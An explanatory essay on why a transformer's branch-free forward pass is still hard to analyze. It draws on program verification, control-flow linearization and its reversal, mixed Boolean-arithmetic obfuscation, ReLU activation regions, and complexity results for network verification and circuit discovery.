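# Why a transformer's forward pass is hard to analyze although it has no loops or branches

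## Straight-line code and the transformer forward pass

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it consists entirely of arithmetic on lists of numbers. In the standard design, the architecture and the length of the input determine the sequence of operations, so a recipe and a legal brief with the same number of tokens go through the same multiplications and additions in the same order.

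Straight-line code is a sequence of instructions that always runs from first to last, with no jumps or loops. People who analyse programs treat it as the easy case, and according to a compiler lecture at Purdue University, it is much easier to reason about than code with jumps. A transformer's forward pass has no loops or branches either, yet researchers find it slow and hard to work out how a trained transformer reaches its predictions.

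### Blocks, branches and loops

The following program adds up the numbers from 1 to n and doubles the total.

```
     i = 1
     s = 0
L1:  s = s + i
     i = i + 1
     if i <= n goto L1
     t = 2 * s
```

The fifth line is a branch, an instruction that uses a value to determine which instruction runs next. If i is at most n, execution jumps to the line labelled L1; otherwise it continues to the last line. Because L1 is earlier in the program, this branch also creates a loop.

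A basic block is a stretch of straight-line code that execution can enter only at its start and leave only at its end. In the program above, the first two lines form one block, the three lines from L1 to the branch form a second, and the last line forms a third. *Control Flow Analysis*, a set of course notes from East Carolina University, shows a compiler turning nested for-loops into labels and conditional jumps like these, and the resulting code can be divided into basic blocks in the same way.

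Control flow is which instructions run and in what order. Data flow is which computed values are used to compute which others. Here, t depends on s, and s depends on i and on its own earlier value. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates the difference with a three-line program. The first line computes a value from the first input, the second computes a value from the second input, and the third combines them. Swapping the first two lines changes the control flow but not the data flow, and the answer stays the same because neither line uses the other's result.

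### Why analysts like code without loops

Straight-line code always finishes. Each instruction runs once, so the length of the program gives its running time.

Straight-line code also needs only one reading, because no jump returns to an earlier line with facts that would change what the analyst concluded there. *Data flow analysis*, from the documentation of the LLVM compiler project, introduces a technique for proving facts about every path through a program. The technique carries facts along the possible jumps until it reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. In the summing program, an analyst who first arrives at L1 knows that s is 0. After one trip round the loop s is 1, so the analyst weakens the claim to "s is at least 0". This still holds after a second trip, so the analysis stops.

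The third advantage is that an analyst can carry a requirement on the output back to the input by substitution. Take two lines:

```
y = x + 5
z = 2 * y
```

Suppose z must be above 20. We can find the values of x that ensure this by working backwards from the last line. That line sets z to 2y, so z > 20 becomes 2y > 20, or y > 10. The line before it sets y to x + 5, so y > 10 becomes x + 5 > 10, or x > 5. Every x above 5 meets the requirement, and no other x does. This condition on x is an example of a weakest precondition, which Kuncak defines in *Paths, Triples, Postconditions, Preconditions* as the largest set of starting states from which every run that finishes ends in a state meeting the requirement.

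The method also works forwards. Kunčak's *Converting Imperative Programs to Formulas* turns the program `x = x + 2; y = x + 10` into the single statement that the new x is the old x plus 2 and the new y is the old x plus 12. The value x held between the two assignments no longer appears as a separate variable.

Branches without loops complicate this but don't prevent it. An if-statement adds an "or" to the formula, and Kunčak's translation keeps the formula to a manageable (polynomial) size. However, each successive if-statement can double the number of paths through the code, so ten can produce 1,024 paths, while straight-line code has only one.

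### What a loop asks for

Now put the doubling step in a loop that runs n times, where n is a whole number, zero or more.

```
y = x + 5
z = y
k = 0
while k < n:
    z = 2 * z
    k = k + 1
```

The requirement is still z > 20. Substitution gives x > 5 if n is 1, as before, x > 0 if n is 2, and x > −2.5 if n is 3. Each increase in n takes one more round of substitution, so the procedure has no end point when n isn't known in advance.

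A loop invariant solves this problem. It is a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. A suitable one here is that z = 2^k · y and k ≤ n. It holds on entry, when k = 0 and z = y. Each pass preserves it by doubling z and raising k by one. When the loop ends, k = n, so z = 2^n · (x + 5), and the requirement for any n becomes x > 20/2^n − 5.

The expression 2^k · y appears nowhere in the code, so a person has to think of it or a tool has to guess it. An invariant can also be true but useless. For example, "k is at most n" holds on every pass but gives no information about z. Barnett and Leino, in *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, describe a program verifier that makes the dependence on the invariant explicit. The verifier removes the jump back to the top of the loop, then discards everything it had established about the variables that the loop changes.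 Only the invariant restores any of that information. The verifier checks the invariant once before the loop and again at the end of a pass. Given only "k is at most n", it could establish that k equals n after the loop above, but nothing about z.

Even the good invariant does not prove that the loop stops. Proving that also requires showing that n − k shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

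None of this work is needed if n is known beforehand. If n = 3, for example, one can write out the doubling three times and delete the loop, which gives straight-line code again, though longer.

### The forward pass, line by line

Albarghouthi finds hardly any loops in neural networks, which he defines as data-flow graphs without cycles. Recurrent networks, an older design for text, apply one step repeatedly, but the number of repetitions is the length of the input, so the loop can be unrolled before the network runs. This is not true of a program whose loop count depends on its input in some complicated way.

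The same holds for a transformer. *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, contains nearly the whole forward pass as a short program in the language Rust, with the sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. That model is old and much studied, which makes it a convenient specimen. Unrolled, the program looks like this:

```
r = embed(tokens)
r = r + attention_1(r)
r = r + mlp_1(r)
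r = r + attention_2(r)
r = r + mlp_2(r)
...
r = r + attention_96(r)
r = r + mlp_96(r)
scores = unembed(r)
```

GPT-3 has 96 layers with two updates each, so at this level of detail the program is 194 lines long.

The first line looks up each token's vector in the embedding, a table that holds one vector of 12,288 numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives one vector for every token position in the text. The running vector at each position, r in the listing, is the residual stream. No later line overwrites it. Each layer takes its input from r by a linear operation, computes an output, and adds that output to r. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any point as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

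Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each attention layer in GPT-3 consists of 96 heads, which run in parallel and add their results together. At position t, a single head does the following:

```
q  = W_Q · r[t]
for every position i up to and including t:
    k[i] = W_K · r[i]
    v[i] = W_V · r[i]
a      = softmax(q · k[1], ..., q · k[t])
update = W_O · (a[1]·v[1] + ... + a[t]·v[t])
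```

The four W's are matrices that are fixed after training. Three of them project the 12,288 numbers down to vectors of 128 (the query q, the keys k and the values v), and the fourth projects the result back up to 12,288. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights a are positive and sum to 1. A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, and its value vector dominates the update. The "for" in the listing runs over positions, and the length of the text determines how many there are.

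The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons per layer, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and about 4.7 million across all 96 layers. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. It takes the dot product of its input vector with r, applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x), multiplies its output vector by the result, and adds this to the total. The blog post calls the operation of a single neuron "almost trivial" and attributes all of the layer's complexity to the sum of so many of them.

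The last line turns r into one score per vocabulary token, again by dot products, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Rust program omits position information, normalisation and constant offsets. Real models have some or all of these, which add more arithmetic but no jumps. Generating a text takes an outer loop that repeats the pass for every new token, but any loop within a pass could be written out in advance.

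In a standard dense model, where every weight takes part on every token, the number of operations depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, but not on what the text is about. *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) counts two operations per token for each weight outside the embedding, a multiplication and an addition. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, that comes to roughly 350 billion operations per token. Attention adds about 4.7 million operations at GPT-3's size for each position that a token attends to, so even at the end of a full 2,048-token input it contributes less than 3 per cent.

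Standard dense models have this property, but designers can give it up. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes models trained to send only some tokens through a given layer's attention and MLP, whereas ordinary transformers spread computation evenly over the input. The number of tokens that get through is set in advance, so the total computation stays predictable, but which tokens get through depends on the text.

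### Substitution in a network

Since the forward pass is straight-line code, the backward method should apply to it, and researchers pose the problem that way. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) define the problem as checking whether every input that satisfies a condition P leads to an output that satisfies a condition Q. The field's oldest benchmark is a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements and picks one of five pieces of advice. One condition is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in, the advice must not be "clear of conflict".

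For a language model it is already hard to write down Q. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what a correct translation from English into Hindi is. But suppose the requirement is modest, say that token A should score higher than token B after a given text. Write d for the difference between the two tokens' scoring vectors. The requirement on the last line is then

d · r > 0

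which is as simple as z > 20. Now step back over one line, the last MLP. Let s be the residual stream before that line, f the nonlinear function, and in_j and out_j the input and output vectors of neuron j. Leaving normalisation aside, substitution gives

d · s + Σ_j f(in_j · s) · (d · out_j) > 0

where the sum runs over 49,152 neurons. The next step back, over an attention layer, replaces s everywhere it occurs, including inside every one of those nonlinear functions. In the two-line program the substituted expressions kept collapsing (x + 5 > 10 became x > 5) because an analyst can undo an addition or a doubling. Nobody can undo max(0, x) in that way, since it sends every negative number to the same zero. So the terms pile up. The procedure is valid at each of the 194 lines, and what it delivers at the top is a correct condition on the input that no person could read.

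Tabulating the network's behaviour is no alternative: with 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible inputs of length ten. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, observes that reverse engineers of ordinary software face the same explosion and get round it by reading the code, which is finite and far shorter than any table of its behaviour. He proposes that researchers treat a network likewise, and sets out the correspondence:

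| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters (the trained weights) |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory, the program's state | Activations (the numbers computed on a given input) |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that it is represented as a direction in the space of activations. Olah offers the table only as an informal intuition, but it shows which parts of a reverse engineer's job remain when a program has no jumps. Someone who opens a binary has no variable names, so they have to divide the memory into pieces that make sense separately and then find out what each piece represents.

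Olah thinks understanding a program's variables matters more than having tidy code. His example is the line y = x + 5, which tells a reader very little until the reader knows what x and y are. He grants that a program written as one giant function would be unpleasant to read, but he calls a program "terrifying" only if its memory does not divide into meaningful variables at all.

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* lists constant running time among the advantages of neural networks over hand-written code, with "zero variability" from different execution paths and almost no danger of an accidental infinite loop. Among the drawbacks, it lists that large networks work well but "it's very hard to tell how". Since the control flow of a forward pass is trivial, the difficulty must come from something else.

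## Machine code with its branches removed

Programmers sometimes obfuscate a program, rewriting it to be harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Software companies do this to protect licence checks and trade secrets, and malware authors do it to slow down security analysts. Most obfuscators make the control flow more complicated, but control flow linearization removes almost all of it. *Combating Control Flow Linearization* (Kirsch, Jonischkeit et al., 2017) defines a linearized program as one that, after some initial set-up, consists of a single basic block that ends in a jump to its own start.

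### Turning an if/else into one block

The following program has four basic blocks, numbered on the left.

```
1:  if x > 10 goto 3
2:  y = x + 1
    goto 4
3:  y = 2 * x
4:  z = y + 3
```

To linearize a program, the obfuscator first gives every variable a scratch copy whose contents never matter. It then adds a variable, `state`, that holds the number of the block that should be running. Each block begins by comparing its number with `state`, then writes to the real variables if they match and to the scratch copies otherwise. Each jump becomes an assignment to `state`, and one real jump at the end restarts the sequence.

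```
start:
    on = (state == 1)
    state[on] = 2 + (x > 10)

    on = (state == 2)
    y[on] = x + 1
    state[on] = 4

    on = (state == 3)
    y[on] = 2 * x
    state[on] = 4

    on = (state == 4)
    z[on] = y + 3
    state[on] = 5

    goto start
```

A comparison here gives 1 if true and 0 if false. `y[1]` is the real `y`, and `y[0]` is the scratch copy. A plain `y` on the right-hand side means `y[1]`.

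Suppose x is 20 and `state` starts at 1. Block 1 is on and sets `state` to 2 + 1 = 3. Block 2 is off, but the processor still computes 21 and writes it to the scratch copy of y. It also writes 4 to the scratch copy of `state`, so the real `state` stays 3. Block 3 is on and sets y to 40 and `state` to 4. Block 4 then sets z to 43. If x is 7 instead, block 2 sets y to 8, block 3 writes 14 to scratch, and block 4 sets z to 11. The processor executes the same instructions in the same order in both cases.

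This program needs only one pass because all its jumps go forwards. A program with a loop also needs the final jump, which starts another pass. When a block sets `state` to the number of an earlier block, all later blocks in that pass are off, and the program resumes at the earlier block on the next pass. Each pass is straight-line code, and the only remaining loop repeats the whole program, much as text generation repeats the forward pass.

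Running every block can crash the program. The original code may check that a memory address is valid before reading from it, but the linearized version reads from the address even if the check fails. Kirsch and colleagues describe a fix in which the obfuscator adds an instruction that substitutes a safe address whenever the block is off.

### The Movfuscator

Kirsch and colleagues knew of only one public tool that linearizes programs, the Movfuscator. Domas presented it at a reverse-engineering conference in *The M/o/Vfuscator* (2015). It compiles C programs into machine code that uses only `mov`, the instruction that copies a value from one place to another. Stephen Dolan had already shown that `mov` alone can express any computation.

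Even a comparison can be built out of copying. To test whether x equals y, the program uses the two values as memory addresses:

```
mov [x], 0
mov [y], 1
mov R, [x]
```

To compare x and y without a branch, the program writes 0 at address x and 1 at address y, then reads address x into R. If x and y are equal, the second write replaces the first and R is 1; otherwise R is 0. The program can then use R to pick an entry from a two-entry table that holds the addresses of a scratch copy and the real variable, in that order. Domas thus turns "if X equals Y, set X to 100" into a write of 100 that always happens, at an address that depends on the comparison.

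Arithmetic works through lookup tables. To add one to a byte, for example, the program reads from a table of 256 entries in which entry 7 holds 8, entry 8 holds 9, and so on. The program also returns to its start without a jump instruction. It first sets the operating system to respond to illegal instructions by going to the program's first line, and it ends with an illegal `mov`.

These changes make programs much slower. Kirsch and colleagues timed an implementation of the standard hash function SHA-256 that normally ran in 0.02 seconds. It took 0.4 seconds after linearization alone, and about a minute when every instruction was also replaced with `mov`.

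In *A Crisis of Existential Import; or, Putting the VM in M/o/Vfuscator*, Domas took the idea further by compiling C programs so that they all ran the same loop of ten instructions. The loop fetches a value from one address, stores it at another and moves on to the next entry in a list of addresses. His examples, the encryption algorithm AES and the game Minesweeper, have identical instructions and differ only in their lists, so an analyst can't tell from the instructions which program is which. Two transformers with the same architecture likewise differ only in their weights.

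### Putting the jumps back

Kirsch and colleagues also built the DeMovfuscator, a tool that reverses the linearization. It recovers the control-flow graph, a diagram with a node for each basic block and an arrow for each possible jump.

The tool first looks for the `on` flag. The set-up code has to switch execution on before the first pass, so the tool searches for a value that starts as true and that the program uses to choose between two addresses, a scratch location and the flag. The tool also identifies each lookup table's operation by testing chosen arguments. For example, 5 and 3 give 8 under addition, 7 under OR, 6 under XOR and 1 under AND, so one result distinguishes these four operations.

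Next, the tool finds every instruction that can set `on` to 1, each of which marks the start of an original block. It traces the data flow backwards from each instruction to get the formula that decides whether the block is on, which in the example above would be `state == 3`. It then uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to find the value that makes the formula true. This value is the block's label. The formula also shows where the program keeps `state`.

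Instructions that set `on` to 0 mark the ends of blocks. The original jump was unconditional if the condition for setting `on` to 0 is constant, and conditional if it depends on other values. Writes to `state` give the destinations. The tool then writes ordinary jumps back into the program. It cannot work out destinations that the original program computed as it ran, but it does find the blocks that such jumps could reach.

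To see how much the recovered jumps helped, Kirsch and colleagues used angr, a symbolic execution tool. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of its inputs. At a branch such as "if x > 10", it splits into two paths and records x > 10 on one and x ≤ 10 on the other. A solver can then find an input that leads down a chosen path. The task was to find a backdoor in a program that asked for a username and password. The backdoor was a fixed set of credentials that bypassed the normal check.

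| | Original | Obfuscated | Jumps restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor found | yes | no | yes |
| Time | 5.1 s | 1,704.3 s | 17.9 s |
| Paths explored | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| File size in bytes | 5,400 | 5,962,776 | 5,962,776 |

On the obfuscated program, angr reached its limit on the number of blocks and stopped. With the limit removed, it ran for six hours and still produced no result. The DeMovfuscator restored the jumps in about 0.18 seconds, and angr then found the backdoor in under 20 seconds.

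The restored program was as large as the obfuscated one and still did its arithmetic through lookup tables, so the difference in results came from the jumps. Symbolic execution tools such as angr divide their work at branches. The obfuscated program had none, so angr explored a single path. However, this evidence comes from one deliberately simple program, and the researchers had to modify the obfuscated file before angr could run it.

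Analysts of a more common kind of obfuscation, called virtualization, also depend on finding a state variable. A virtualizing obfuscator translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. The interpreter tracks its position with a virtual program counter, which does the same job as `state`. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) recovers the original control flow by tracking this counter. It succeeded on 988 of 1,000 test programs, while an earlier leading method recovered complete control-flow graphs for only 68. It assumes that each interpreter has a dedicated counter, and it finds that counter with rules of thumb suited to known obfuscators.

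A program can also be hard to analyze when its control flow is fully visible. Sudhir and colleagues describe a short program that computes a hash of a number and prints "Correct!" if the hash has a particular value. For each decimal digit of the input, the program multiplies the running hash by 33, adds the digit, and XORs the result with a shifted copy of itself. They ran angr and Z3 on the unobfuscated version, and after three hours had found no input that produced the right hash. The correct input has ten digits, so for that input the loop could be written out as ten rounds of straight-line code. Those rounds mix arithmetic with bitwise operations, a mixture that obfuscators also use deliberately.

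### Arithmetic with no branch to recover

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic obfuscation replaces a simple expression with a complicated one that always has the same value. One of its basic identities is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y)

XOR and AND work on numbers written in binary, one column at a time. XOR gives 1 where the two bits differ, and AND gives 1 where both bits are 1. Take x = 13 and y = 11:

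```
13           =  1101
11           =  1011
13 XOR 11    =  0110  =  6
13 AND 11    =  1001  =  9
6 + 2 * 9    =  24
```

The result is 24, which equals 13 + 11. The identity works because XOR adds each column without carrying, while AND marks the columns that produce a carry. A carry moves one column to the left, which doubles its value.

The right-hand side still contains a plus sign, so an obfuscator can apply the identity again:

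x + y = ((x XOR y) XOR 2(x AND y)) + 2 · ((x XOR y) AND 2(x AND y))

With the same numbers, this is (6 XOR 18) + 2 · (6 AND 18) = 20 + 4 = 24. Each round doubles the number of times x and y appear, so ten rounds produce an expression with 1,024 copies of each. The result is straight-line code, and the original had no branches either. A real obfuscator uses many identities and can apply different ones to different parts of the expression.

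An analyst can't simplify the resulting code with school algebra, because the rules fail when code mixes arithmetic with bitwise operations. For ordinary multiplication, x · (y + z) equals x · y + x · z, but this is false if AND replaces multiplication. If all three variables are 1, the left side is 1 AND 2, which is 0, and the right side is 1 + 1, which is 2. The rules of Boolean logic aren't enough either, because they don't cover addition with carries.

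Linear expressions are a large class that turned out to be easy to analyze. A linear expression is a sum of constants times purely bitwise expressions, such as (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y). Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022), in *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, prove that two linear expressions are equal on all inputs if they agree whenever every variable is 0 or 1. This works because bitwise operations act the same way on every bit position and a linear expression only adds the results with fixed weights, so its values on single bits determine its values on all inputs. With two variables, four checks are enough. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the example above gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, as x + y does, so the two are equal on all inputs.

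The researchers who introduced this kind of obfuscation published the main idea behind the shortcut in 2007, but their theorem contained an error. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler suggest that the error may be why nobody used the idea to simplify expressions for so long.

Outside the linear class, the four checks can give a wrong answer. The simplest case is x², which equals x when x is 0 or 1 and differs from it at 2. In *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2023), the same two researchers give a less obvious one:

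(x AND y) · (x OR y) + (x AND NOT y) · (NOT x AND y)

On zeros and ones this agrees with x AND y. But the expression is a disguised form of x · y, so for x = 1 and y = 2 it gives 2, while x AND y gives 0. The twice-rewritten sum above is also outside the linear class, because it has a doubling inside an XOR. The four checks happen to suggest the right answer for it, but an analyst has to confirm that answer another way. For nonlinear expressions, Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler replace awkward parts with temporary variables and simplify the pieces repeatedly. They do not claim to solve every case this way, and they left open whether the general form could provide solid protection.

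Recent tools can simplify nearly all of the expressions that researchers have collected. Trail of Bits' *Simplifying MBA obfuscation with CoBRA* (2026) describes a tool that simplified 72,960 of 73,066 expressions from seven datasets, or 99.86 per cent. The tool checks each result on random inputs or proves it with Z3. These are the developer's own figures, and about three quarters of the expressions were linear. In the 106 failures, carries link the arithmetic and bitwise parts too closely for current methods to separate them.

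Another approach ignores the obfuscated expression and searches for a short formula that gives the same outputs. The difficulty then depends on the length of that formula, not the length of the obfuscated expression. Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, gave their search program 16 input-output pairs for each of 2,340 randomly generated expressions. They measured size by counting operators and variables, so x + y has size 3. With a 60-second limit, the program found nearly all formulas up to size 11. Neither it nor the two tools they compared it with found any above size 16.

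### What made recovery possible

The DeMovfuscator succeeded because the compiler had put a switch into the program, the `on` flag. This flag is always exactly 0 or 1, stays at one address, and is used at the start and end of every original block. Kirsch and colleagues identify this as the weakness of linearization and recommend that future obfuscators hide the flag and the state variable better. They also argue that every linearized program must contain something similar, because there must be a way to determine whether each block's results should count.

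That argument applies to programs that someone converted from separate blocks, but training produces a transformer's weights by adjusting them to improve its predictions. This process doesn't reserve a location for a state variable or force any value to be exactly 0 or 1. If a network does choose between procedures, the choice could be spread across many of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream, and the procedure it did not choose might still affect the output.

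The successes with mixed Boolean-arithmetic depend on a similar condition, that a short formula exists. Simplifiers can reduce a page of symbols to x + y because somebody wrote the page by expanding x + y. The search program of Bathie and colleagues also needs a short formula to find, and nobody knows in advance whether part of a trained network has one.

Networks may be easier to analyze than obfuscated programs in one way, because ordinary training isn't designed to defeat analysis and may leave regularities that an obfuscator would have removed. The Movfuscator, for example, shuffles registers and reorders instructions so that analysts can't recognize patterns. But it is harder to tell whether an analysis of a network is correct. Kirsch and colleagues could compare a recovered control-flow graph with the original C program, whereas an ordinary language model has no readable source code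 to compare with.

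## Choices made without jumps, and the cost of checking every case

A network without branches still has to treat different inputs differently. The absolute value of a number is a small example. A programmer would normally write it with a branch:

```
if x > 0:
    y = x
else:
    y = -x
```

Two neurons give the same result without one. Many networks use ReLU(x) = max(0, x) as the nonlinear function in each neuron, and

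|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −5, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5. Both neurons run every time, and the one that doesn't apply contributes zero.

A full if/else works in a similar way. The program linearized earlier set y to 2x if x was above 10 and to x + 1 otherwise. Suppose that a previous layer has computed a flag c, which is 1 if x is above 10 and 0 if not, and that both candidate values lie between 0 and 100. Then

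y = ReLU(2x − 100·(1 − c)) + ReLU(x + 1 − 100·c)

For x = 20 the flag is 1, so the first term is 40 and the second is ReLU(21 − 100) = 0. For x = 7 the flag is 0, so the first term is ReLU(14 − 100) = 0 and the second is 8. Subtracting 100 makes the unwanted value negative, so ReLU sets it to 0.

### Activation patterns

A ReLU neuron is on if its input is above zero and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a given network input is the set of neurons that are on.

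Once an analyst fixes the activation pattern, neurons that are on pass their input through unchanged, and neurons that are off output zero. Only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so backward substitution works again. For example, the requirement |x| > 20 becomes x > 20 when the first neuron is on and x < −20 when the second is on. An activation pattern corresponds to a path through the branches of an ordinary program.

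A network with n ReLU neurons has 2^n conceivable patterns, but inputs can't produce all of them. The two neurons for |x| are never both on, because x and −x can't both be positive. In a network with two inputs and one layer of neurons, each neuron divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, on one side of which it is on. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight conceivable patterns never occurs. Ten lines give at most 56 pieces, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns. In general, one layer of n neurons that reads d numbers has at most

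C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Within each region the network is a single linear formula.

This bound helps little at the scale of a language model. A layer of GPT-3's size has 49,152 neurons that each read 12,288 numbers. If they were ReLU neurons, the bound for one layer at one token position would still allow about 2^39,900 regions, compared with 2^49,152 patterns.

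Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding neurons to one layer does. The function |x| has two straight pieces. Subtracting 4 and taking the absolute value again gives | |x| − 4 |, a zigzag with four pieces. Subtracting 2 and taking the absolute value once more gives eight. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, can produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons reading one number can produce at most 21.

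Trained networks don't seem to come close to these maximums. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the expected number of regions in a network with freshly initialized random weights is far below the exponential maximum. In experiments, the count also stayed low throughout training, even when the task was to memorize data and more regions would have helped. But there can still be far too many regions to check one by one.

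### Smooth functions and attention

Many transformers use a smooth function in place of ReLU, which removes the sharp boundary between on and off. A common one is GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004, so a neuron with a strongly negative input is almost off but not quite. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the formula for |x| gives these results:

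| x | \|x\| | GELU(x) + GELU(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.992 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

Far from zero, the network still behaves as if only one of two cases applied, but near zero it mixes them, and no finite list of linear formulas describes it exactly.

Attention selects in the same soft way. If a head gives two positions scores of 5 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the head copies almost entirely from the first position. With scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the head adds a blend of both. No finite difference in scores makes a weight exactly zero, although floating-point rounding can. An analyst could ignore weights below 0.01, but would then have to show that the many small contributions don't add up to a change in the output.

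### Models that do select

Some current models make hard choices within a forward pass, so they don't quite fit the description of a transformer as a fixed list of operations. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert based on the residual stream, and only the few with the highest scores run. The text therefore affects which weights the processor reads.

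Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Large 4, of which 52 billion, or about 5 per cent, are active. Its Small 4 model has 128 experts, and the company says four are active per token. If each layer chooses 4 of the 128, each token has 10,668,000 possible choices per layer and about 10^14 combinations across two layers.

Top-k sparse attention chooses among token positions in a similar way. It computes a quick score for each earlier position, keeps the k positions with the highest scores, and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. The Mixture-of-Depths models described earlier likewise send only some tokens through a layer.

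An analyst could rewrite any of these models as straight-line code by running every expert and multiplying the unselected outputs by zero, much as a linearized program runs every block. But the rewritten function's output can still jump after a small change in the input, which can't happen in an ordinary ReLU network. A ReLU neuron's output starts from zero when the neuron turns on, so the network's output changes gradually. In a model that selects four experts, a small change in the input can move an expert from fifth place to fourth, and the model then uses a different set of weights.

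Hard routing also lets the analyst record which experts ran, much like a trace of the blocks executed in an ordinary program. But each expert is an MLP with thousands of neurons, so knowing that expert 57 ran doesn't explain what it computed.

### Decidable and tractable

A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. Many questions about programs with unrestricted loops are undecidable. Turing showed, for example, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops.

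For a ReLU network, by contrast, an analyst can determine whether any input that satisfies condition P leads to an output that satisfies condition Q, where both conditions are lists of linear inequalities. For each activation pattern, the question becomes a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that standard algorithms solve efficiently. There are finitely many patterns, so the analyst can check them all.

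A question is tractable if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The time needed to try every pattern grows faster than that. A network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns.

Better methods can skip most patterns on many networks, but probably no method is fast on all of them. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

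Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed that the problem is NP-complete but found gaps in both halves of Katz and colleagues' proof. The first half used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes". But inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a short one always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving one linear program. The problem is therefore tractable if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network grows.

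For the second half, one has to show that a fast method for checking networks would solve some problem already known to be NP-complete. The usual choice is 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

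If A is false, B is true and C is false, the ReLU receives 1 and the clause is 0. In every other case the ReLU receives 0 or less and the clause is 1. A network can evaluate all the clauses in parallel and add the results. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the sum equal to the number of clauses.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a network accepts every number in between. The original proof tried to exclude those numbers with a small extra network, but it let some of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

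z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The first two terms add up to the absolute value of x − ½, so z is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. Requiring z = 0 for each input closes the gap. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this half of their proof differently, but according to Sälzer and Lange, the other flaw remained in the extended version of the Katz paper.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one layer and one output. They contrast this with conventional programs, where the difficulty of deciding whether one state can lead to another comes from the length of the path between them. In a neural network, the number of layers fixes that length, and the difficulty comes from the width of the state.

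### Searching for a subnetwork

Verification checks whether a network has a given property. Researchers who reverse engineer a network often ask instead which neurons produce a certain behaviour, and they call such a set of neurons a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalized many versions of this question for MLPs and worked out how hard each one is.

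One version of the problem is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of at most u neurons that still gives the original output when an analyst deletes all the others. This is NP-complete if the output only has to match on one given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is hard because there are so many sets to try.

If a circuit has to match the full network's output on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit requires searching for an input on which the two differ. This version of the problem is complete for Σp2, a class that contains NP and that researchers believe is larger. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference in difficulty between the two versions helps explain why circuits tested on one dataset often fail on other inputs.

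Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the search for the smallest circuit tractable either. Adolfi and colleagues show that there is probably no algorithm whose cost grows exponentially only with the number of layers, which would be manageable for shallow networks. This holds even if the cost may also grow exponentially with the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit. None of these parameters limits how many neurons a hidden layer has. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one doesn't help, because they also rule out several standard kinds of approximation.

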